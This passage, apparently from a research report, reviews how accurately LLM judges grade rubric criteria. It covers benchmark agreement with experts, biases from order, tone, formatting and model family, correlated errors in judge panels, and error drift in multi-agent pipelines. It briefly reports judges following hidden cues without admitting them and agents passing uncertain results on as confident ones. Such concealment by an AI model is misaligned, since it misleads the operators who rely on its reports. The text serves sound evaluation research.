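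Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording. The two large gains fit this conclusion, but the large loss doesn't, since Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six judges on trajectories. The sample was also small, with about 170 trajectory cases, of which perhaps 30 were unmet, so a handful of changed verdicts could move a score by several points. The results do show that a prompt that improves one judge can make another worse.

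Grading several criteria in one call did little harm on reports. With four criteria per call, no judge lost more than 1.9 points, though some lost up to 6.5 with three. Grading four per call would cut the flood pipeline's calls from 600,000 to 150,000. The results for reports cover at most four criteria per call, so they don't support putting all 20 in one call.

Every judge graded trajectories less accurately when given four or five criteria per call. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria and 35.4 with five. It had scored 80.8 on the full set, so a 35.4-point loss would leave it no better than guessing. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the difficulty of making several decisions about one long text. Formatting problems may also have contributed, because the harness assigned a random verdict whenever it could not parse a judge's answer.

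Repeated votes helped, within limits. If a judge has a probability p of giving the right verdict on a criterion, and its votes are independent, the majority of three votes is right with this probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge has a 0.7 chance of grading a criterion correctly, taking the majority of three independent votes raises that chance to 0.78. If the chance is 0.3, voting lowers it to 0.22. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors but reinforces errors that the judge makes more than half the time.

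Most of the gain from adding votes came within the first three to five. With five votes, the gain was at most 1.1 points on reports and 4.3 on trajectories. GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points lower on trajectories with nine votes than with one. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the trajectory criteria, and adding votes made it wrong on those more consistently.

Running the judge repeatedly can also help an operator find problems. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) run the judge several times on each goal an agent should reach. The majority verdict decides the score, and their program also analyses how much the verdicts varied. A 3–2 split suggests that the criterion is unclear or the evidence is hard to read. This analysis can't detect an error that the judge repeats every time.

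### Tests with lawyers, financiers and a security expert

Three other benchmarks compared judges with professionals. For one of them, *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 legal and financial questions and 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals. To choose a judge, they had two experts and three models grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the questions. The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. Average agreement with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The experts scored slightly higher on macro F1, at 0.813 against 0.802 for the best judge.

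Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheap and agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Still, 0.6 is only moderate agreement. Unclear goals don't seem to be the reason, because in a separate check experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria. They agreed more on what a good answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contained it.

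*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for questions about Chinese law. Three legal experts and Qwen3.6-27B graded six models' answers to the same 50 questions. On average, the judge matched an expert on 79.36% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. It agreed with the experts more closely on how the models ranked, putting 90% of model pairs in the same order.

LexRubric reports no kappa between experts, so 0.589 could be near the limit of what any judge could reach or well below it. The experts' pay suggests that they worked fast. Each received about $1.50 per question, which covered six answers with an average of 19 criteria, or little more than a cent per verdict. By comparison, Peng and colleagues' labels cost about $10 per case at the reference wage they cite. Some of the disagreement in LexRubric may therefore come from the experts' errors.

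*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement. Agents investigate a copy of a hacked server's disk and write reports on the attack and how to repair the damage. Judges score each checkpoint, such as a malicious file that the agent should have found, from 0 to 3 for detection and from 0 to 2 for the repair plan. One security expert graded 10 runs on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's agreement with the judges, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.94.

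This version of kappa suits graded scores because it weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. If an expert and a judge each gave the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, matched in 75% of cases and otherwise differed by one point, ordinary kappa would be 0.67, but quadratic-weighted kappa would be 0.90. The 0.94 in SecRespond therefore doesn't mean that the judges matched the expert's exact score 94% of the time, and it can't be compared directly with the 0.589 in LexRubric.

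Wang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.96 between the expert's scores and the judges'. Correlation is an even weaker test, because a judge that always scored one point below the expert would have a perfect correlation but never give the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, as measured by kappa.

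### Why the results vary so much

| Source | Human check | Reference for the judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2,458 cases, two labels each | Final labels after a recheck | Balanced accuracy up to 94.7 (reports) and 89.4 (trajectories) |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 101 tasks, two answers each, two experts | Each expert separately | Kappa 0.535 to 0.605 |
| Chen and colleagues | 50 questions, six answers each, three experts | Each expert separately | Kappa 0.589 |
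| Wang and colleagues | 60 checkpoints, ten runs each, one expert | One expert | Quadratic-weighted kappa 0.94 |

A large part of the difference between RuVerBench and the two legal and financial tests could come from the reference. Single experts make mistakes, and these count against the judge. In the simplest case, half the criteria are met, and the judge and the expert err independently and equally often on both kinds. If the judge is right with probability j and the expert with probability e, then:

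kappa between judge and expert = (2j − 1)(2e − 1)

By this formula, two graders who are each right 88% of the time have a kappa of about 0.58, close to what PRBench found between its experts. Either grader would have a kappa of 0.76 against perfectly correct labels. A judge can therefore be fairly accurate and still have a kappa of only about 0.6 with a single expert. The calculation overestimates the judge's accuracy if judges and experts often make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

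*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), an analysis of earlier studies, reports that raw agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies. Agreement also depends on which expert reference the judge is compared with. In an extreme example, one judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

Many studies compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In two 2026 studies, the judge agreed with people slightly less than people agreed with each other. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), which concerns literature surveys written by agents, kappa was 0.65 between the judge and people and 0.70 between people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where judges and people decided whether a model's response violated a rubric, the corresponding kappas were 0.71 and 0.76.

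Agreement also depends on the criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis. The kappa between the majority of three judges and the human consensus was 0.74 overall, but it ranged from 0.34 for the criterion "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral". It is easier to see that a reply contains no referral than to decide when it starts to embellish a delusion. Many of SecRespond's checkpoints are similarly concrete, which probably contributed to its high figure.

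Estimates of agreement from small samples are very uncertain. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with recorded incidents and found a weighted kappa of 0.20 over 17 risks. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be anywhere from worse than chance to moderate.

The number of verdicts can make a check look larger than it is. The LexRubric check has about 5,700 verdicts per expert, with an average of 19 criteria for each answer, but they concern only 50 questions, and a judge that misunderstands a point of law may misgrade all six answers to the same question. Similarly, an operator who checks 200 verdicts on flood reports may find that only 20 of the criteria are unmet. A judge that recognises 18 of those 20 might recognise anywhere from about 70% to 97% of unmet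 criteria over many more reports.

### What the tests leave out

Before labelling began, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One of these required a report to use "the most up-to-date information" without giving a date or source to check against. They also excluded criteria that depended on personal preference or missing information, or that combined several independent conditions. These exclusions were reasonable because a test needs labels that other people can reproduce, but an operator's judge has to grade every criterion in the rubric.

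The missing 6% of criteria probably had little direct effect on the scores. If the best judge had matched the human label on only half of them, its score on reports would have fallen from 94.7 to about 92. The bigger difference is that experts had written and reviewed the source criteria before Peng and colleagues filtered them, while a rubric that an operator drafts in an afternoon will probably contain many more unclear criteria. The published scores are best read as what judges achieve with well-written rubrics.

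For research reports, RuVerBench tests whether the judge can tell if a report covers what a criterion describes, not whether it can check the report's facts. The judge receives the question, the report and one criterion, but doesn't open the pages that the report cites. If a criterion requires the flood report to give the cost of the Thames Barrier and the source of that figure, a report with the wrong cost and a real but irrelevant source could pass. The human label would also be "met", so the benchmark would count the judge as correct.

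## Which errors do judges repeat, and do more judges help?

Repeated votes from the same judge correct most of its random errors, which it would probably not make again on the same packet. They don't correct systematic errors, where something in the packet or the criterion misleads the judge nearly every time. Adding different judges can correct a systematic error, but only if they don't share it.

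### Separating bias from chance

Judges differ widely in how often their verdicts change when they grade the same material again. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran five judges three times each on the same material. When rating news summaries from one to five, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave different scores in 24.6% of the comparisons between two runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5, running at its least random setting, did so in 2.2%. For yes/no verdicts on medical conversations, the rates were 8.6% for Luna and zero for Haiku.

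A consistent judge can still be wrong. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tested a criterion that a response fails if it asks the user follow-up questions, using a response that consisted only of such questions. Haiku's explanation was correct that the response failed because it asked follow-up questions, but its verdict was "met". GPT-6 Luna also passed the response. Since Haiku rarely changes its verdict, more votes from it would probably repeat the error.

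A systematic error is usually called a bias when it comes from a feature that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers. To test for one, researchers change only that feature and count how many verdicts change. But some verdicts would have changed anyway. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract:

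excess = share of verdicts that change after the alteration − share that change on a plain repetition

Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 15% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places and about 9% when it received the same prompt again, which suggests an order bias of only about 6 points.

Lukassen and colleagues applied this test to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, using pairs of answers in which the better one was known. The 2026 judges are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts.

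| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
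| Worse answer carries a strong model's name | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |

### Order, length, style and family

The best-known bias of early LLM judges was favoring an answer because of its position. The newest LLMs show almost none of this bias, but older open models still do. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges built on 2024 models on every pair of answers in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of the pairs. A judge choosing at random would change its pick in half of the pairs, so a higher rate means that the judge is following position.

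Order bias also occurs in typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had it, with an excess of 8 to 24, although every prompt told them to ignore the order. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities cancels the effect but doubles the cost. Order bias does not arise when an operator grades one flood report at a time.

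Length bias has reversed in many judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges penalise it, which makes them less accurate when the better answer is the padded one. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured length bias in slightly older models, on a scale where zero means no preference. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter answers at −0.12. An operator therefore can't assume that a judge favours long reports.

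Judges also tend to equate wordiness with length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges and people rated how verbose models' answers were. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A judge checking whether the flood report is concise could therefore penalise a long report that wastes no words.

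Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. The five judges had a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly favouring text with headings and bullet points over plain prose, while their order bias was at most 0.04. These judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

Tone still affects current judges' verdicts. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the better answer with a version GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the 2026 LLM judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often, and the typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. However, some of the rewrites are plainly worse. For example, one answer to a simple sum about car prices now includes "for crying out loud". A human grader might mark that down too, so part of the measured bias may be sound judgment. The tests also don't cover the calm,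 confident style in which agents usually write reports.

The citation results are ambiguous in the same way. The 2026 judges favored answers without citations, but every citation was invented and some were implausible. Whether judges also penalize citations to real sources remains to be tested. If they do, they could underrate a well-sourced flood report.

A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to measure, because a judge that often picks its family's answers may simply be recognising good answers. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from the same four. Under the Qwen judge, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons and the other families' answers won 46.0% on average, an apparent bias of 16 points. But Qwen's answers also won 54.4% under the other three judges, which leaves a preference of 7.6 points.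 The Yi judge looked unbiased because Yi's answers won only 49.7% of their comparisons under it, but they won 42.1% under the other judges, so its preference was also 7.6 points.

Judges favoured answers from their own model family by an average of 6.7 points across the four families. Awuni and colleagues note that this is larger than most gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public chatbot ranking. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%. In Soumik's tests, preferences between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not consistently follow the judge's own family. An operator who compares two second-stage agents should still avoid a judge from the same family as either of them.

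In all these tests, the judge chooses the better of two answers. Tone and formatting probably influence a judge less when it applies a narrow yes/no criterion, although Lukassen and colleagues did not test this. Family preference does seem to extend to rubric grading, since Pombal and colleagues found it there in a 2026 study cited by Awuni and colleagues.

Reading the judge's explanations is a poor way to look for bias. In *The Silent Judge*, Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani found that judges followed irrelevant cues in the prompt without acknowledging them.

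### How wording moves a score

The wording of a criterion can shift verdicts on many reports in the same direction. Suppose one version of the flood rubric requires the report to "cover" every city the user listed, and another requires it to "explain how each listed city paid for its defences". A report that gives one city a single line may pass the first version and fail the second. If the criterion carries three of ten points, each report that fails under the second wording loses 0.30 of its score, even if the judge grades it many times.

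Negative wording is another risk. Two judges misgraded the criterion about follow-up questions because "met" meant that something was absent. Rewriting such a criterion as a penalty criterion, which describes the fault itself, can often avoid this.

Han and Kim cite a 2026 study by Huynh and colleagues in which representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to raise judges' agreement with human graders, while more complex rubrics lowered it. This is consistent with the large losses Sharma and colleagues saw when a model expanded each criterion to about a hundred words. But rewriting a rubric need not lower agreement. When Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite whole rubrics once, with an instruction to add no new requirements, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

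The text around the criteria also matters, and even its layout can change verdicts. On medical conversations, Han and Kim's panel reached a macro F1 of 0.681 against physicians when it received the physicians' guideline and returned only a score, but 0.619 with the benchmark's official grading template. When Lukassen and colleagues moved the same text into different fields, typed decision models changed about 5% of their verdicts.

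A judge can also depart from its rubric when it gives an overall score. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found such departures by measuring how much of the score the explicit criteria explain. This is a reason to calculate the total from the separate verdicts instead of asking the judge for it.

### Clarifying a rubric without human labels

When several judges disagree about a criterion, the cause may be unclear wording. An operator could have a model rewrite the disputed criteria until the judges agree, which would cost far less than paying experts. Han and Kim tested this idea in October 2026 on three collections that people had already graded: 400 news summaries, 1,000 medical conversations and 360 chatbot dialogues.

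Han and Kim divided each rubric into small clauses, 75 in total. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then applied the clauses to a fifth of the material. For each part of the rubric, Han and Kim selected up to half of the clauses, choosing those the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote these 23 clauses after seeing the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. As a control, it rewrote 23 other clauses in the same way. Neither rewrite used human grades. The judges then graded the remaining material with each version of the rubric.

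Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for more than two graders. They compared the panel's scores with human scores, using a standard measure for each collection. The table shows the change from the original rubric, with 95% intervals.

| Material | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
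| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chatbot dialogues | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On news summaries, the judges agreed with each other more, and the gain over the control was slightly larger, at 0.074, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not improve. On the other two collections, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with the experts met Han and Kim's criteria for an effect. The fall on medical conversations was not statistically significant once they corrected for nine comparisons.

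The likely explanation is that a model can remove an ambiguity from a clause without information about how the people who graded the material understood it. Suppose three judges accept a one-line mention of a city as coverage and two do not. If the model rewrites the criterion so that a mention is enough, all five judges will agree, but they will all be wrong if the flood experts wanted a paragraph on each city.

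The experiment doesn't prove that such edits never help. Only 5 of the 34 medical criteria changed, affecting 15% of the verdicts on those conversations, so even a useful edit would have had little effect on the total. Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, which may have made it easier for them to agree. Still, on all three collections, rewriting the control clauses gave slightly better agreement with people than rewriting the disputed ones, although the differences could be due to chance. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses and a small set of human labels to decide what they should mean.

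### The arithmetic of panels

Suppose three judges are each right on 90% of criteria and make their errors independently. The formula for three votes by one judge also gives the accuracy of their majority:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The panel is right 97.2% of the time and makes fewer than a third as many errors as one judge.

Now suppose all three judges get the same 6% of criteria wrong, perhaps because they misread the same kind of wording. To keep each judge's accuracy at 90%, each also makes independent errors on another 4% of criteria, or about 4.3% of the remaining 94%. On those remaining criteria, two or more judges are wrong together only about 0.5% of the time:

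majority accuracy = 0.94 × (1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.935

Voting has removed nearly all of the judges' independent errors but none of the errors they share. The panel is right 93.5% of the time, and adding more judges with the same shared errors could not raise its accuracy above 94%.

In this example, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.57, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors. Real panels can come close to that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons of two answers. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. On a set of safety questions, the majority vote was right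 68% of the time, slightly below the three models' average of 71%.

How much judges' mistakes overlap depends on the task. The leading judges in RuVerBench made mostly different mistakes, but an operator should still measure the overlap on the flood rubric.

A common formula turns the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

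For the three judges of Hossain and colleagues, the formula gives an effective number of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correlation was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of that accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

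Kohli's panel also did about as well as its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Identifying the best judge requires human labels, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice for an operator who has none. The experiment may exaggerate the judges' shared errors, because a third of the items were the ones human annotators disagreed on most, where the "correct" answer is itself doubtful.

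More varied judges share fewer errors, but they may also be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok still did better. Typed decision models are cheap enough to add in large numbers, but Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues changed their verdicts and those of LLM judges on largely the same prompts.

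Another approach is to give less weight to judges that duplicate each other, as *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends. In Kohli's tests, established weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they used the correct answers. Weighting can't recover a correct verdict that no judge has given. Accurate judges also agree because they are right, so measuring how much of their agreement comes from shared errors requires labelled examples.

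Human labels can be more useful than more judges. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a method that uses five labelled datasets to estimate and correct each judge's bias. The method's largest error was 1.2%, about half that of the best panel of 14 models.

Shared errors also make a comparison look more certain than it is. If ten judges each vote on the same 100 pairs of flood reports, the operator has 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. In tests of this size, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference between two sets of answers in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

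A panel is therefore most useful against errors peculiar to one judge, and it may make manipulation harder.

### What an audit can reveal

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing LLM judges that Google set out in October 2026. The auditor first has the judge grade the same output several times and measures how much the scores vary. Large differences suggest an ambiguous rubric. The auditor then measures how well the judge agrees with human experts, correcting for chance. Finally, Google recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion and at least two different models for each output.

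Repeated grading reveals only random error. Claude Haiku 4.5 would do very well on this part of the audit while still passing responses that it had correctly described as failing. Comparing two models misses any errors they share, so if both favour neat formatting, their agreement will look like evidence that they are accurate.

Only comparison with experts can expose an error that every judge makes. The comparison needs careful labels, and *Build an expert judge*, another Google guide, from Chrome for Developers, says 30 labels from a specialist are worth more than 300 from non-experts. Thirty labels are enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding by the judge, but too few to measure its accuracy precisely.

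Comparing a judge's grades with expert labels can miss a bias, even when there are many labels. If every labelled flood report has headings and bullet points, the comparison can't show how the judge treats plain prose. If all the reports come from one model, it can't show whether the judge prefers models related to itself. And if formatting also sways the experts, the judge's bias will look like accuracy because its grades match their labels.

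None of the three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, involves altering an output on purpose. A test that changes only the presentation needs no human labels, because the correct verdict stays the same. The operator could remove the headings and bold type from 50 flood reports, keep every fact, and grade both versions on the 20 criteria. Grading the originals a second time shows how many verdicts change by chance. If more verdicts change when the formatting is removed, that suggests a formatting bias. The same method works for padding but not for family preference, because rewriting a report with another model could also change its quality. To detect that bias, the operator has to compare how judges from several families grade the same reports.

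## Why is second-stage work harder to grade?

A second-stage agent can merge its notes faithfully and still write a false report if the notes were wrong. The judge has to decide both what the agent did with the notes and whether the report is true. The text that agents pass to each other often leaves out the information the judge needs to answer these questions separately.

### What gets lost between agents

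Suppose one of the forty first-stage agents in the flood pipeline opens an old newspaper article that predicts that a city's new sea wall will cost up to €560 million. The agent writes in its note that the wall cost €560 million, but the finished wall cost €480 million. The note doesn't name the article, so the second-stage agent can't see how old or reliable the source is. The note also leaves out the original wording, which showed that the figure was a forecast and an upper limit.

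Agents can also drop their own doubts. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is named for what happens when an uncertain decision reaches the next agent as a finished result with no sign of doubt. An agent that hesitated between €480 million and €560 million can write the same note as one that never saw a second figure. In the paper's small experiments, every receiving model became less overconfident when the handoff included a signal of uncertainty. Shi and colleagues consider a confidence score alone too crude, since it doesn't explain why a result is doubtful, and propose passing on part of the first model's internal state. For grading, a few plain words such as "forecast, one newspaper" would be more useful, because a judge can check whether the report keeps them. In some of the debate systems covered by *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*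 (2026), agents already state their confidence and remaining uncertainties before the final judgment.

Claims also change without any single obvious mistake. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through chains of five small models. They took the claims from a fact-checking collection whose evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Each model had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next but had nothing to verify the claim with.

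| Chain | Same meaning after one agent | Same meaning after five | Unsupported share of details after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model throughout, text only | 74.7% | 62.7% | 31% |
| Five different models, text only | 93.5% | 31.3% | 59% |
| One model throughout, with a source record | 98.1% | 97.0% | 2% |

In the mixed chain, the share fell most, from 79% to 42%, when the fourth model, Mistral 7B, took over. The models always ran in the same order, so one weak model may explain much of the result.

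The record in the last row held each claim's source, evidence, support status and history. It almost stopped the drift, but it also gave the claim its own field, which made copying it the obvious choice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the source from the effect of the format. Copying one sentence is also far easier than merging forty sets of notes.

Citations in the finished report only partly make up for a missing record. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that once agents have paraphrased and merged the evidence, neither matching words nor a citation is enough to trace a claim to its support.

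### From a number to a sentence

The wrong cost of the sea wall now moves through the flood pipeline. Another note says, correctly, that the national government contributed €240 million. The second-stage agent works out the government's share:

240 / 560 = 43%

The right answer is 240 / 480, or 50%. The agent then concludes from its wrong percentage that the city had to find most of the money itself, when the city actually paid half.

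Each step makes the error harder to find. To check the note, a judge only has to compare one number with a reliable source. To check the percentage, it has to work out which two numbers the agent used and trace both. The final sentence contains no number, and nothing in it would lead a judge to check the cost of the wall. A judge with only the notes would recalculate the 43% and find the conclusion well supported.

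### An experiment with planted errors

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured this effect in a chain of four agents that write about company accounts. A researcher extracts figures from official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a text of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks that text for internal consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text. The questions came from FinanceBench, where the numerical answers are known.

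After the researcher finished, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims in each agent's output without seeing the filings. A deterministic check compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output checked | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the number check found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
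| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Error detection fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. Both methods missed the same 23.7% of errors in the final text, although at least one method had caught each error earlier.

Part of this decline may be harmless, because each percentage is a share of all 346 errors, and an error that the writer left out of the report counts as undetected. In a separate run on Gemini 2.5 Flash without any checks, only 60.7% of the planted values were still in the final report. That count can understate how many errors survived, because it misses those that remain only as a percentage or a conclusion rather than as the planted number. Singh and Pawar also don't report how often GPT-4o flagged correct figures, and a judge that flags more figures will find more errors.

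The same Gemini pipeline also ran with a number check at the end, and then with a check after every handoff. The share of errors that survived fell from 60.7% to 58.4% with the end check, and to 16.2% with checks at every handoff. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their end check could only detect errors, whereas the checks between agents passed corrections on. Because the end check couldn't change the report, the drop of 2.3 points, or eight errors, is probably variation between runs. A fair test would have sent the report back for correction after the end check.

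Singh and Pawar also report that the last of the three handoff checks caught only 10.7% of the errors, and infer that nearly 90% are beyond recovery by that point. But the 10.7% is again a share of all 346 errors. The earlier checks had already removed most of the planted values, and only 24.6% were still in the writer's text, so the last check may have caught about four in ten of the errors that remained. Checking early helps, but less than Singh and Pawar suggest.

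The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 20.0% with the end check to 68.6% with checks at every handoff, yet the average score from the judge that graded the finished reports fell from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one. The judge graded internal consistency without seeing the sources, so it could detect these gaps but not the improvement in accuracy. An operator who relied on its scores would have chosen the pipeline with the end check, which left false figures in four out of five reports.

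### Would the flood pipeline behave the same way?

The basic mechanism should apply to any pipeline that turns facts into calculations and prose, but the percentages will probably differ. Company accounts suit this kind of experiment because most figures have one exact value. The cost of a sea wall, by contrast, depends on the price year and on whether the total includes land and pumping stations, so a judge may have trouble deciding what counts as an error.

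Planted errors also differ from natural ones. A program alters figures at random, whereas the €560 million looks plausible because a newspaper printed it. Plausible errors are the hardest to catch. When Singh and Pawar had four models check the researcher's output, the models found 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. But some natural errors could be easier to catch, for example if the note still contains the word "planned". The experiment didn't cover amounts that were off by less than 15%.

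The agents and the main judge were older models. Qwen3.5-397B, the strongest model in the comparison, found 87.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, while GPT-4o found 72.0%. Singh and Pawar project that Qwen3.5-397B would find only 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report, but they didn't test it there.

Finally, their agents work in a single line, while the flood pipeline has forty working side by side. Agents that share a task can correct each other. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six arrangements of agents that answer questions from Wikipedia. Giving the error to every agent lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, while giving it to one agent lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points. In those tests, however, all the agents worked towards the same short answer. If only one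 of the forty flood agents reads about the sea wall, none of the other agents' notes will contradict an error it makes about the wall.

### Asserting an error and reporting it

When two notes contradict each other, a good report may have to mention the wrong figure. Suppose a second agent reads the city's accounts and notes the correct cost of €480 million. The report then explains that the accounts give €480 million and an earlier newspaper article gave €560 million. A judge told to fail any figure that conflicts with the known cost could fail this sentence, even though it is accurate and useful.

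Misgrading of this kind cast doubt on a result Rodrigues published in June 2026. The experiment planted errors in teams of three agents. When every agent's output went to its teammates, the team's hallucination rate, meant to measure false assertions, rose from 0.492 to 0.658. Rodrigues took this to mean that wrong values were spreading from agent to agent.

Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdraws that claim. The June runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody can check whether that judge counted reported errors as assertions. The new study instead uses the outputs of a later version of the experiment. In its main task, three agents planned a trip together, and one of them, the booking agent, had instructions that named the wrong city. A judge flagged every statement that was incompatible with six known facts, and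 the share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when all the agents could read each other's work. For the new study, three judges from different companies labelled each fact in 1,832 outputs. The labels showed whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed one to another source, gave only correct values or didn't mention the fact. The share of facts with a wrong value of either kind is a simple sum:

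mentioned = asserted + attributed

On the new labels, sharing messages changed the three rates like this:

+0.200 = −0.021 + 0.220

(The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Nearly all of the increase came from agents that reported the booking agent's claim. The other two agents produced 50 of the graded outputs after seeing the wrong city. According to the judges' majority labels, 49 of these outputs attributed the wrong city to another source, one gave only the correct city, and none adopted the wrong city.

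A short calculation shows how large the distortion was. The other two agents wrote five of every eight graded outputs, and the wrong city affected two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. If all their outputs mentioned both wrong values and asserted neither, the rate would rise by

5/8 × 2/6 = 0.208

The measured increase from these outputs was 0.204, so with the original judge's question, a team that openly discussed an error could look almost as bad as one that had fully accepted the error.

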